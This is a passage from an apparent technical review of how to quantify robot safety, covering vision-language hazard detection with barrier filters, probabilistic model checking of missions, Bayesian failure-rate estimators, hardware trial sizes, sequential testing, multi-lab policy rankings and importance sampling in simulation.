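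A mistake in the equations is harder to guard against. The train example treats the strength of the brakes as an unknown constant, and its bounds can only get tighter. If rain makes the rails slippery halfway through the journey, the bound from the dry section becomes false, and the shield has no rule for loosening it. Fisac and colleagues' drone, by contrast, could lower its confidence in its model during a flight. The train proof also covers only the hazard of passing the point $e$, and not, for example, a car stuck on a level crossing before that point.

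### Hazards that a language model has to name

All these filters need a person to list the hazards beforehand. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, try to remove that requirement with a system called CORE. It works in a loop:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and names safe and unsafe areas, such as "on the floor" or "around the wet-floor sign".
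2. An image-segmentation network finds these areas in the picture, and depth readings place them on a map with 20 cm cells.
3. The map defines the barrier function $h$, and a filter makes the smallest change to the robot's intended motion that satisfies the barrier condition.

The theorem states that the robot's chance of ever entering an unsafe area is at most $\delta$:

$$P(\exists t:\ x_t\notin\mathcal S)\le\delta$$

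where $\mathcal S$ is the safe set. It requires CORE to detect each hazard before the robot enters it, with at least a stated probability per look. In tests on 100 images, the chosen vision-language model got 85% of the unsafe areas right. If each look were independent, two looks would miss a hazard only about 2% of the time. But a model that doesn't recognise a certain sign will probably miss it every time, as with the reflection that set off three alarms in a row.

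To allow for this, the theorem sets aside part of the risk for surroundings where detection fails persistently. Ravichandran and colleagues used a third of a total risk of 10%. The certificate therefore holds only if such surroundings make up no more than about 3.3% of cases, and a hundred images from the team's own test settings can't establish that for a stranger's home. The model also took 4.1 seconds per image, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would cross the 4 m of floor assumed safe at the start before the model finished one image.

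CORE was tested in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, with goals placed to lead the robot into danger in half of the 60 runs. It prevented 28 of the 30 unsafe attempts, compared with five for a version with safety rules written in advance and none for plain obstacle avoidance. This is strong evidence that reading the scene helps with hazards like a row of traffic cones, which a robot could easily drive between.

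On a real four-legged robot, CORE handled 26 of 30 runs correctly, including 13 of the 15 with a hazard. The barrier filter caused none of the failures in the real or simulated tests. The theorem assumes that the vision-language model recognises danger in time, but in two of the simulated runs it did so too late.

Ravichandran and colleagues take the simulated success rate of about 93% as support for their 90% guarantee. But with 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 78% to 99%, so the true rate could be below 90% and the guarantee false.

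## Calculating mission risk with probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk of a whole mission from the probabilities of its individual steps. A buyer wants to know this overall risk, since a delivery or an inspection contains many risky moments. Most of the theorems about thresholds and filters cover only one prediction, one run or one kind of hazard.

### From a mission to a Markov model

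A Markov model lists the situations, or states, that a robot can be in, and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in the next step. These probabilities may depend on the current state but not on how the robot got there. Where the robot has a choice, the model lists its possible actions, each with its own transition probabilities. Once engineers fix how often the robot takes each action $a$ in state $s$, written $\pi_a(s)$, they can combine these into a single transition probability:

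$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \pi_a(s)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,a)$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) models an underwater vehicle that looks for a panel of valves and turns one. The model has six states in three layers: normal operation, unsafe conditions such as muddy water, and failures. In one simulated mission, the vehicle searched 75% of the time at a speed that gave it a 5% chance per step of finding the panel, and 25% of the time at a speed that gave it a 3% chance, so its overall chance was 4.5% per step.

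Engineers write the safety requirement in a formal language that the software can check. "The chance of collision before docking is below 1%" becomes

$$P_{<0.01}\,[\,\neg\text{docked}\ \,U\ \,\text{collision}\,]$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $U$ means "until". To check it, a program such as PRISM calculates the chance $x_s$ of an eventual collision from each state $s$. It sets $x_s$ to 1 for a collision and 0 for a successful docking, and solves the equations

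$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

for the states in between.

### Fifty encounters

Take a robot that passes 50 places where it might meet someone. A person is present in 10% of these encounters, the robot's detector misses 2% of people, and every miss causes a collision. The chance of a collision is then $0.1\times0.02=0.002$ per encounter. The chance $x_i$ of a collision from encounter $i$ onwards is

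$$x_i=0.002+0.998\,x_{i+1},\qquad x_{51}=0$$

Working back from the end gives a mission risk of $1-0.998^{50}$, or 9.5%. A detector that misses 2% of people therefore falls far short of the 1% requirement. Meeting it would require a miss rate of about 0.2%.

If the engineers know only that the miss rate lies between 1% and 4%, the mission risk lies between 4.9% and 18.2%. Even a risk of 4.9% breaks the requirement, so they can reject the detector without more data.

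The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, both in whether someone is present and in whether the detector misses them. The same 2% miss rate could instead come entirely from a dirty lens that makes the detector miss everyone in 2% of missions and nobody in the rest. The chance of at least one collision per mission would then drop to about 2%. The expected number of collisions would stay the same, because a robot with a dirty lens would hit about five people per mission if nobody stopped it.

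Assuming independence can also make the risk look far too low, as with the robot at the tall shelf. If the robot takes three pictures of each person and stops when it detects someone in any of them, the mission risk is 0.004% if the misses are independent but still 9.5% if all three misses share one cause. Engineers can represent such a cause by adding a state such as "lens dirty" to the model, but only if they have thought of that cause.

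### A neural network inside the model

The 2% miss rate in this example stands in for a whole camera and neural network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, made the same substitution for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from each camera image. The researchers sorted positions into five groups and headings into three, then counted how often the network chose each group in 11,108 test images. The results for heading were:

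| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages became transition probabilities. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading, looks up the controller's response, and moves the aircraft accordingly. PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft either leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line.

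The published probabilities show how one such failure develops. When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller has a 27% chance of steering right, mostly because the network has mistaken a straight heading for a left one. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading right, where the controller has a 3.7% chance of steering right again and breaking the heading limit. Multiplying these gives about a 1% chance of failure within two steps. The matching failure to the left is thousands of times less likely because the network recognises left headings much better, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

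The team also modelled a runtime check that uses patterns in the network's internal activity to recognise images the network is likely to misread. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The network is more accurate on the 82.1% of images that pass, which reduces the two-step risk of breaking the heading limit to about 0.4%. This supports adding the check, but neither risk figure is a good estimate for a real aircraft, because the model's steering is so crude that one turn moves the aircraft into a different position group.

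The chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million if images fail the check independently, but low sun on the camera could easily make all ten fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet and that these conditions don't change.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the assumption of fixed conditions by using a separate error rate for each environment, such as bright or dark. In the 50-encounter example, a detector that misses 1% of people in daylight and 6% at night has an average miss rate of 2% if a fifth of encounters happen at night. That average gives a mission risk of 9.5%, which is too high for a mission entirely in daylight (4.9%) and too low for one entirely at night (26%).

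### Choosing a controller from the error rates

Engineers can also use the model to design the robot's behaviour. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method called DeepDECS, which works in three stages:

1. Run one or more checks on each test image, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 80% or whether small changes to the image would alter its answer. Measure the network's error rates separately for each combination of results.
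2. Start with a Markov model of a robot that perceives everything correctly, and add these error rates.
3. Search for controllers that meet the requirements, and keep those that no other controller beats on every objective.

One of their two simulated tests involved a mobile robot that could collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicted whether the robot was on a collision course, and the controller decided whether to go on or wait. The controller had to complete the journey without a collision at least 90% of the time, and to balance further reductions in risk against a longer journey. The researchers assumed that collisions caused only damage and delay, and the 90% requirement would be a poor standard around people.

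The benefit comes from treating reliable and unreliable predictions differently. Suppose that, in the 50-encounter example, 80% of images pass a check, and the detector misses 0.5% of the people in those images and 8% of the people in the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 2%. If the robot waits whenever an image fails the check, and waiting always prevents a collision, its mission risk falls from 9.5% to 2%. However, the robot makes about ten stops per mission, most of them with nobody there.

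Calinescu and colleagues describe their controllers as guaranteed to meet the requirements. The guarantee applies to the model, whose error rates come from a limited set of test images. If the measured miss rate is 2% but the real one is 4%, a controller can meet the 90% requirement in the model but fail to meet it in use.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents SADEEPDECS, a method that, when a network changes after deployment, calculates a new controller from the network's new error rates. The method helps only if the robot has correctly labelled examples from its new surroundings, which it needs to measure those error rates.

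### Estimating rates from few failures or none

Test data often contain no examples of the most important events. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, although the data are also compatible with a rate of about 1 in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for sampling error by calculating confidence intervals for the mission risk, but the software couldn't get beyond a time horizon of four steps within two hours. Without intervals, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

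Bayesian estimators offer another way to get intervals, by combining the data with prior knowledge. If an event has happened $k$ times in $n$ opportunities, a common estimate of its probability is

$$\hat p=\frac{n_0p_0+k}{n_0+n}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior estimate and $n_0$ is the number of observations that the prior counts for. Since engineers can rarely justify exact values for these, Zhao and colleagues let them give a range for each. The formula's lowest and highest results over those ranges then form the interval.

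In the 50-encounter example, engineers might put the miss rate between 1% and 4% and give this prior the weight of 100 to 300 observations. The table shows the results if the robot then meets 200 people.

| Data | Interval for the miss rate | Mission risk |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% to 4% | 4.9% to 18.2% |
| 4 misses in 200 | 1.4% to 3.2% | 6.8% to 14.8% |
| 20 misses in 200 | 4.6% to 8% | 20.6% to 33.1% |

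With four misses, the data agree with the prior and the interval narrows. Twenty misses contradict the prior, and the interval becomes wider than it was before any data. Engineers can take this widening as a sign that something is wrong. But the new interval still excludes 39.5%, the mission risk implied by the observed miss rate of 10%. An engineer who reads the interval as the full range of plausible risks would be too optimistic.

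Catastrophic failures need a different estimator, because engineers usually redesign a robot after one, which makes the old data obsolete. They are left with records that contain no failures. Zhao and colleagues ask engineers only for their confidence $\theta$ that the failure is impossible. Many priors fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the highest estimate. After $n$ opportunities without a failure, the expected probability of failure is at most

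$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,(n+1)}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\Big)^{n}$$

For 1,000 opportunities, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the failure is impossible | Upper limit on the estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 90% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

Every row uses the same data, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the prior. The method is conservative about everything except $\theta$, for which the engineers need separate evidence.

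The researchers tested both estimators on 49 simulated missions of the underwater vehicle. They set the true chance of catastrophic failure at 10 in a million each time the vehicle was in the relevant unsafe state. With a prior confidence of 90%, the method estimated 32 in a million, a safe overestimate. With 99%, the same data would have given about 3 in a million, less than a third of the true value. For the next mission, the model gave a chance of success between 85.7% and 96.1% and a chance of catastrophe between 0.08% and 0.16%.

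One of the seven intervals for more common events ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032 and missed the true probability of 0.001, because the prior range started at 0.001 and pulled the estimate upwards. These intervals are therefore not guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time, or at any other rate. The test was also easy, since the data came from a simulated model with the same structure as the one used for the analysis.

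### Recalculating during a mission

A robot can keep updating these estimates as it works. To save computing power, the software derives a formula for the risk before the mission, such as $1-(1-0.1m)^{50}$ for a miss rate of $m$, so the robot only has to insert the latest values. When the simulated underwater vehicle did this on its 50th mission, its risk intervals widened for about 100 steps and then began to narrow, although conditions had not changed. A short run of data can contradict a correct prior by chance, so a robot that aborted as soon as the intervals widened would abort many good missions.

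In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) use updated risk estimates to choose what the robot does next. Their simulated vehicle inspects six chains that moor floating wind turbines and cleans the dirty ones with a water jet. Before each cleaning attempt, it compares plans for which remaining chains to clean. It rules out any plan that has more than a 5% chance of catastrophic damage or would use too much energy, then picks one that cleans the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first, seven after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The vehicle gave up some of its later cleaning and succeeded on the third try.

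The catastrophic-damage estimate in this study uses a rate $\lambda$ per unit of time. Engineers divide the possible rates into ranges and state their confidence $\theta_i$ in each. After a time $t$ without damage, the highest estimate that fits their statements is

$$\lambda_u=\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m}\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_it}\,\theta_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lambda_it}\,\theta_i}$$

with each $\lambda_i$ confined to its own range. Take numbers close to those in the study, with an hour as the unit. The engineers are 88% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, give a 10% chance that it is between that and 1 in 10 million, and leave 2% for anything higher. After 100 hours without damage, the upper estimate is about 1 in 13,000 per hour. Nearly all of it comes from the last 2%, because the engineers set no upper limit for that range. Being more precise about the rates they consider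 likely would barely change the result.

In this study, the vehicle's state is always known, and only the transition rates are uncertain. In muddy water, a robot may also misidentify its state. The 2018 study argues, without reporting a test, that its method could reveal such an error, because a vehicle that fails to detect the mud would keep searching without finding the panel, and several estimates would contradict their priors at once.

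### Whether anyone can model an open setting

He et al. (2025), who favour probabilistic safety claims over absolute ones, doubt that explicit models can work for robots in open settings. They argue that engineers can't specify the right transition probabilities for a complicated environment. Simplifying the model leaves out the rare cases that cause accidents, while loosening it to cover every case makes the calculated risk too high to be useful.

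A kitchen described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states, too many for anyone to measure the transitions between them. In the 50-encounter example, engineers who don't know how the detector performs in smoke could let its miss rate range from 0% to 100%, but the mission risk would then lie between 0% and 99.5%.

He and colleagues prefer to estimate the risk directly from samples of what happens. In one example, they use the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a value below zero means a crash. Engineers can record the shortest gaps and use extreme value statistics to estimate how often the gap would fall below zero, without modelling why drivers behave as they do. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind such estimates often fail in practice, and their combined approach still uses explicit models for simple situations.

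Defenders of explicit models can answer that sampling also relies on assumptions, but they are harder to see. Anyone who uses a crash rate from 1,000 trips to predict future risk assumes that future trips will resemble those 1,000, and the rate doesn't show which differences matter. In the Markov model, the share of encounters with people present is explicitly set at 10%, so a hospital manager who knows that the figure is 30% on her wards can correct it. She can also recalculate the risk for a longer route without new trials. The risk rises from 9.5% for 50 encounters to 33% for 200.

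A robot can also correct its model as it learns. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, accepts that fixed, hand-written models are impractical in open-ended settings and proposes that robots learn their models and keep checking them against experience. In one example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although forklifts use it. The checking software should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has hardly any data from it. When the robot encounters something unfamiliar, a language model would write a new Markov model for a program like PRISM to check.

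This is a research agenda without experimental results. Updating probabilities can't add a hazard that has no state in the probabilistic model. If the language model leaves forklifts out of the program it writes, PRISM can correctly calculate from that program that the robot will never hit one, even if there are forklifts where it works.

The objection is strongest for a robot that moves freely around a stranger's home, and weakest for an underwater vehicle with a short list of tasks and known ways to fail. For robots between these extremes, engineers can settle it by comparing a model's forecast with real missions, using mannequins where a collision could hurt someone. If a model predicts a collision in 9.5% of missions, about 19 out of 200 should have one. Forty would show that the model is missing something important. None of the case studies on taxiing, collision avoidance or underwater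 work made this comparison with a real machine.

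## Hardware trials and the number of runs a failure rate requires

Engineers can also run the real machine many times and count its failures. They don't need to model how often the detector misses people or how the lens gets dirty, because the physical robot has those faults. But ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a robot has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

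$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Fifty clean runs give an upper limit of 5.8%. The twelve successful emergency stops of Ding and colleagues' humanoid give a limit of 22%.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires. If the engineers want to allow one failure, the chance of at most one failure, $(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}$, must be 5% or less, which requires over 50% more runs. The last column assumes five minutes per run, including the time to reset the scene.

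| Claimed failure rate | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Time for the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 2.4 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 250 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 2,500 hours |

Before testing starts, engineers have to choose between 2,995 runs with no failures allowed and 4,742 runs with at most one. If they plan 2,995 runs but extend the test to 4,742 whenever they see one failure, a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

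The test can also reject robots that meet the permitted failure rate. A robot that fails once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 75% chance of passing, a robot would need a failure rate about one-tenth of the permitted rate.

### Independent runs, a fixed system and representative conditions

Fifty runs might consist of ten in each of five kitchens. If the kitchen determines the outcome, perhaps because of its lighting, the engineers have only five independent results, and the robot could still fail in up to 45% of kitchens.

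Salako and Zhao (2022) model such dependence in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. Assessors state how confident they are that failures cluster or that they spread out. Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 1,000 runs overall, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next run, as might happen with a loose cable. The robot then has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, compared with 5% if its failures were independent.

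The system must also stay the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to structuring safety arguments, requires all the test runs behind a reliability claim to use the same software version. Versions can perform very differently. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared a towel-folding policy at two stages of a single training run, and its success rate rose from 56% to 92%.

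Reliability growth models are meant to account for updates by fitting a trend to past failures. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied them to 51 months of Waymo's test data on human drivers taking over from the car. They concluded that the models could help engineers plan tests if they keep checking and correcting the predictions. Even when failures have been falling, though, the next update may introduce a new fault.

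Finally, tests must represent the conditions in which the robot will be used. Snyder and colleagues tested a policy for wiping up spills that succeeded in 80% of runs with a familiar towel and mug, but in 28% with different ones. *Narrate2Nav*, a 2025 study of robots navigating around people, left out a scenario with crowds because every model did worse in it. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but a safety claim about busy places needs those runs.

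### Toyota's blind trials

Most hardware trials in robotics compare two policies, and Snyder and colleagues put the usual number of runs at 10 to 60 per setting. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 1,800 real runs, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. A large behavior model is a generalist policy, here trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team tested whether such a model, after further training on one task, does better than a policy trained on that task alone.

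The robot was a pair of arms at a table, and its tasks ranged from moving a kiwi to coring and slicing an apple. The procedure guarded against bias in several ways:

1. An evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image.
2. Each policy ran from that same arrangement, in random order, without the evaluator knowing which policy it was.
3. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.
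4. Other people rechecked the answers for about 27% of the runs.

The large behavior models did better than the single-task policies when results were pooled over tasks, but on five long tasks that were new to the model, the difference in success rate was statistically significant in only two. With 50 runs and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the trials could easily miss smaller differences. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few runs.

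These trials are good evidence about which training method works better, but they weren't designed to measure rare failures. The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because policies are easiest to tell apart there. The people who rechecked the answers also disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases. In a test of 2,995 runs, that would leave about 69 disputed results, when a single real failure would be enough to defeat the claim. (People may agree more readily about a collision than about whether a breakfast table is properly set.)

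After the trials, the team found a coding error in how it had scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real runs would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect of a correction in smaller-scale simulations. The 1,800 runs therefore tested the version with the error.

### Stopping a trial early

Evaluators often check the results as they come in and run a few more trials if the difference isn't yet significant. This raises the chance of a false finding, as it did when the engineers extended their 2,995 runs. A sequential test lets evaluators check the results after every run without raising that chance.

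Snyder and colleagues' version, called STEP, compares two policies. The evaluators first fix a maximum number of runs, such as 200 per policy, and a total risk of a false finding, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the runs, so in this example each pair of runs adds 0.025 percentage points. A computer works out in advance which scores are lopsided enough to stop at, so that the probability of two equally good policies reaching such a score by any given run stays within the risk allowed up to that run.

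| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Runs per policy before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, two stages of training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Spill wiping, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | none after 100 |
| Carrot on plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | none after 100 |

The ranges come from setting different maximum numbers of runs. For the last two comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that evaluators would have to allow up to 500 runs per policy, if the observed success rates are the true ones. An eight-point improvement observed in 20 runs is therefore very weak evidence of any true improvement.

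Sequential testing can't reduce the 2,995 clean runs needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. A clean record is the most favourable result possible, and a robot that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 runs has more than a 5% chance of a clean record at any earlier point. Stopping early does help to reject bad robots, because one that fails in 5% of runs will have its first failure after 20 runs on average.

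### Rankings from seven laboratories

A trial in one laboratory tests a robot in few environments. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads testing across seven institutions that own the same type of robot arm. Evaluators choose any scene and task, then run two policies back to back from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. They score each policy's progress and say which they preferred.

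A standard way of turning such preferences into a ranking gives each policy a strength $s$, so that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty. In RoboArena, they ranked seven generalist policies from 612 paired comparisons. They also ranked the policies exhaustively by running all seven in every scene, 4,284 runs in total. The RoboArena ranking was closer to the exhaustive one than was the ranking from a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks. However, the exhaustive ranking included the runs from the paired comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage.

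The wide choice of scenes makes RoboArena's conditions more representative, but it ranks policies only by differences in their estimated strengths, which don't give failure rates. Two policies could have the same strengths whether they both knock over a glass in one run in ten or one in a thousand. Evaluators also sometimes preferred a policy because it moved faster or more confidently, which isn't always safer. New policies must first pass a trial with an evaluator ready to intervene, so the data probably exclude some of the most dangerous ones.

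*RoboColosseum* (2026) also ranks policies by paired trials and can direct runs to the pairs whose order is least certain. This reduces the number of runs needed for the ranking. But a policy that is clearly the best would get few further runs, even if its failure rate is still poorly known.

### Collisions hidden by success rates

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that steer a robot towards a goal using only camera images. They used a tracked vehicle and the four-legged Spot in five places: a corridor, an office, a room with several similar doors, a staircase and a snowy car park. Spot's own controller prevents collisions, but the tracked vehicle has no such protection. The published collision counts cover the tracked vehicle's runs in the corridor and the office.

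| Network | Corridor: runs with a collision | Office: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested |

Guerrier and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying almost entirely on success rates, usually based on how close the robot gets to its goal. In their corridor runs, NoMaD collided every time but ended 0.56 metres from the goal on average. It would have scored 100% if success had meant ending within a metre of the goal.

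Across both places, 25 of the 55 runs ended in a collision, which is strong evidence that these networks need separate collision protection. The evidence for ranking them is weaker. NaviBridger was clearly worse than ViNT in the office, but a gap as large as that between ViNT and GNM could easily arise by chance. Three runs without a collision in the corridor are compatible with a collision rate of up to 63%. Guerrier and colleagues observe that more sophisticated designs didn't avoid collisions, but in the office the simplest network, GNM, collided more often than NoMaD.

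Collision rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers define and count collisions differently. Guerrier and colleagues ended a run at the first contact, so each run could have at most one collision. *PixelNav*, a 2025 paper on camera-based navigation, has an operator correct the robot's path after a collision and reports the average number of collisions per run. *Narrate2Nav* also counts a collision whenever a person has to give way to the robot.

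### Hybrid and end-to-end systems on the same robot

None of these trials compares a system that uses probabilistic inference with an end-to-end network on the same hardware. *CARE* (2025) comes fairly close because it adds explicit collision avoidance to NoMaD and ViNT, but the added part steers the robot away from obstacles without computing a belief. It therefore resembles the ATACOM safety layer more than a hybrid method. To check the setup, the researchers ran both networks alone in a familiar place, and each completed all ten runs without a collision. Ten such runs are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%. NoMaD also collided three times in Guerrier and colleagues' corridor, so a collision-free record in one place may not predict performance in another.

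Fisac and colleagues' drone is a better example, since it flew over the same fan with and without a Bayesian check, but it made very few flights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 10% and 20%, researchers need about 200 runs of each system. For rates of 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 of each.

Hardware trials could also use PixelNav's distinction between hitting an obstacle the camera can see and hitting one that is out of view. A robot that keeps a belief about objects it has passed should hit fewer out-of-view obstacles than a robot that doesn't. If it did, but hit just as many visible ones, that would be evidence that the belief was responsible for the reduction.

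### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, took the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The calculation is the same as for clean runs, with miles in place of runs:

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

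A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, about 274 million miles. If anyone died during the trial, the cars would have to drive further.

Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but in service and with many versions of the software. The distance is therefore now feasible for a large fleet, but it is still too far for a test that a new version must pass before it carries passengers, and too far for a company with five hospital robots.

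### The least favourable prior

Zhao and colleagues point out that such calculations leave out everything engineers knew before the road test. Bayes' rule can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify such a prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state a single belief about the failure rate instead of a full prior, such as 90% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least confidence in the final claim. The underwater-vehicle study used this approach in its estimates of catastrophic failure.

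Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p_c$ be the higher rate in the claim. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the rest just above $p_c$, because an unacceptable robot is most likely to produce a clean record if it only barely misses the limit. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

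$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_c)^n}$$

The table shows how many failure-free runs are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, when the prior statement is about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence | Clean runs needed | Chance that a robot failing once in 1,000 runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 4% |
| 70% | 2,329 | 10% |
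| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the number of runs required falls to little more than a quarter of the original 2,995. For Kalra and Paddock's problem, 90% prior confidence that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 76 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

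In the 90% case, most of the final confidence comes from the prior, which sets the starting odds at 9 to 1. The 830 clean runs only roughly double those odds, to 19 to 1. If the assessors could justify a prior of only 70%, the same runs would give 83% confidence instead of 95%. With a 50% prior, they would give 68%.

With this method, a single failure also reduces the guaranteed confidence in the claim from 95% to zero. The assessors' statement allows a prior that puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero, and one failure rules that rate out. To get any confidence after a failure, the assessors have to say more at the outset, such as the lowest failure rate they consider possible.

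Support for $\theta$ might come from simulated runs, a proof about the safety filter or the record of a similar machine. If neither that evidence nor the 830 runs include wet floors, the confidence will be too high for a robot that encounters wet floors. A company could support a figure of 90% by showing that about nine in ten of its earlier designs that passed the same checks went on to fail less than once in 10,000 runs, but three earlier designs would be too few to show this.

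## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulated runs can supply some of the prior confidence that shortens a hardware trial, since thousands of copies of a robot can run at once and a collision hurts nobody. But plain simulation, which draws each run at random from the conditions expected in use, is slow at measuring rare failures. If a robot fails with probability $p$, the relative standard error of a failure rate measured over $n$ runs is

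$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At five minutes each, the runs would take nine and a half years on one simulator running in real time, or three and a half days on a thousand. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, the thousand simulators would need nearly a year, and engineers would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the software.

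### Making dangerous conditions common

In importance sampling, engineers test dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then count each failure for less. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions of run $i$, and $f$ is 1 if the robot fails and 0 otherwise. $P(x)$ is the probability of those conditions in use, and $q(x)$ is their probability in the test.

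Suppose floors are wet in 1% of a robot's errands, and the robot falls in 1 of 100 errands on wet floors and never on dry ones. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If engineers make the floor wet in half the test runs, the robot falls in 1 of 200 runs, and each fall gets a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. The estimate is still 1 in 10,000 on average, but reaching a 10% standard error takes about 20,000 runs instead of a million.

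Making every floor wet would halve the number again, but the test would then miss any failure on dry floors. The estimate is correct on average only if the test gives some probability to every condition in which the robot can fail (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025).

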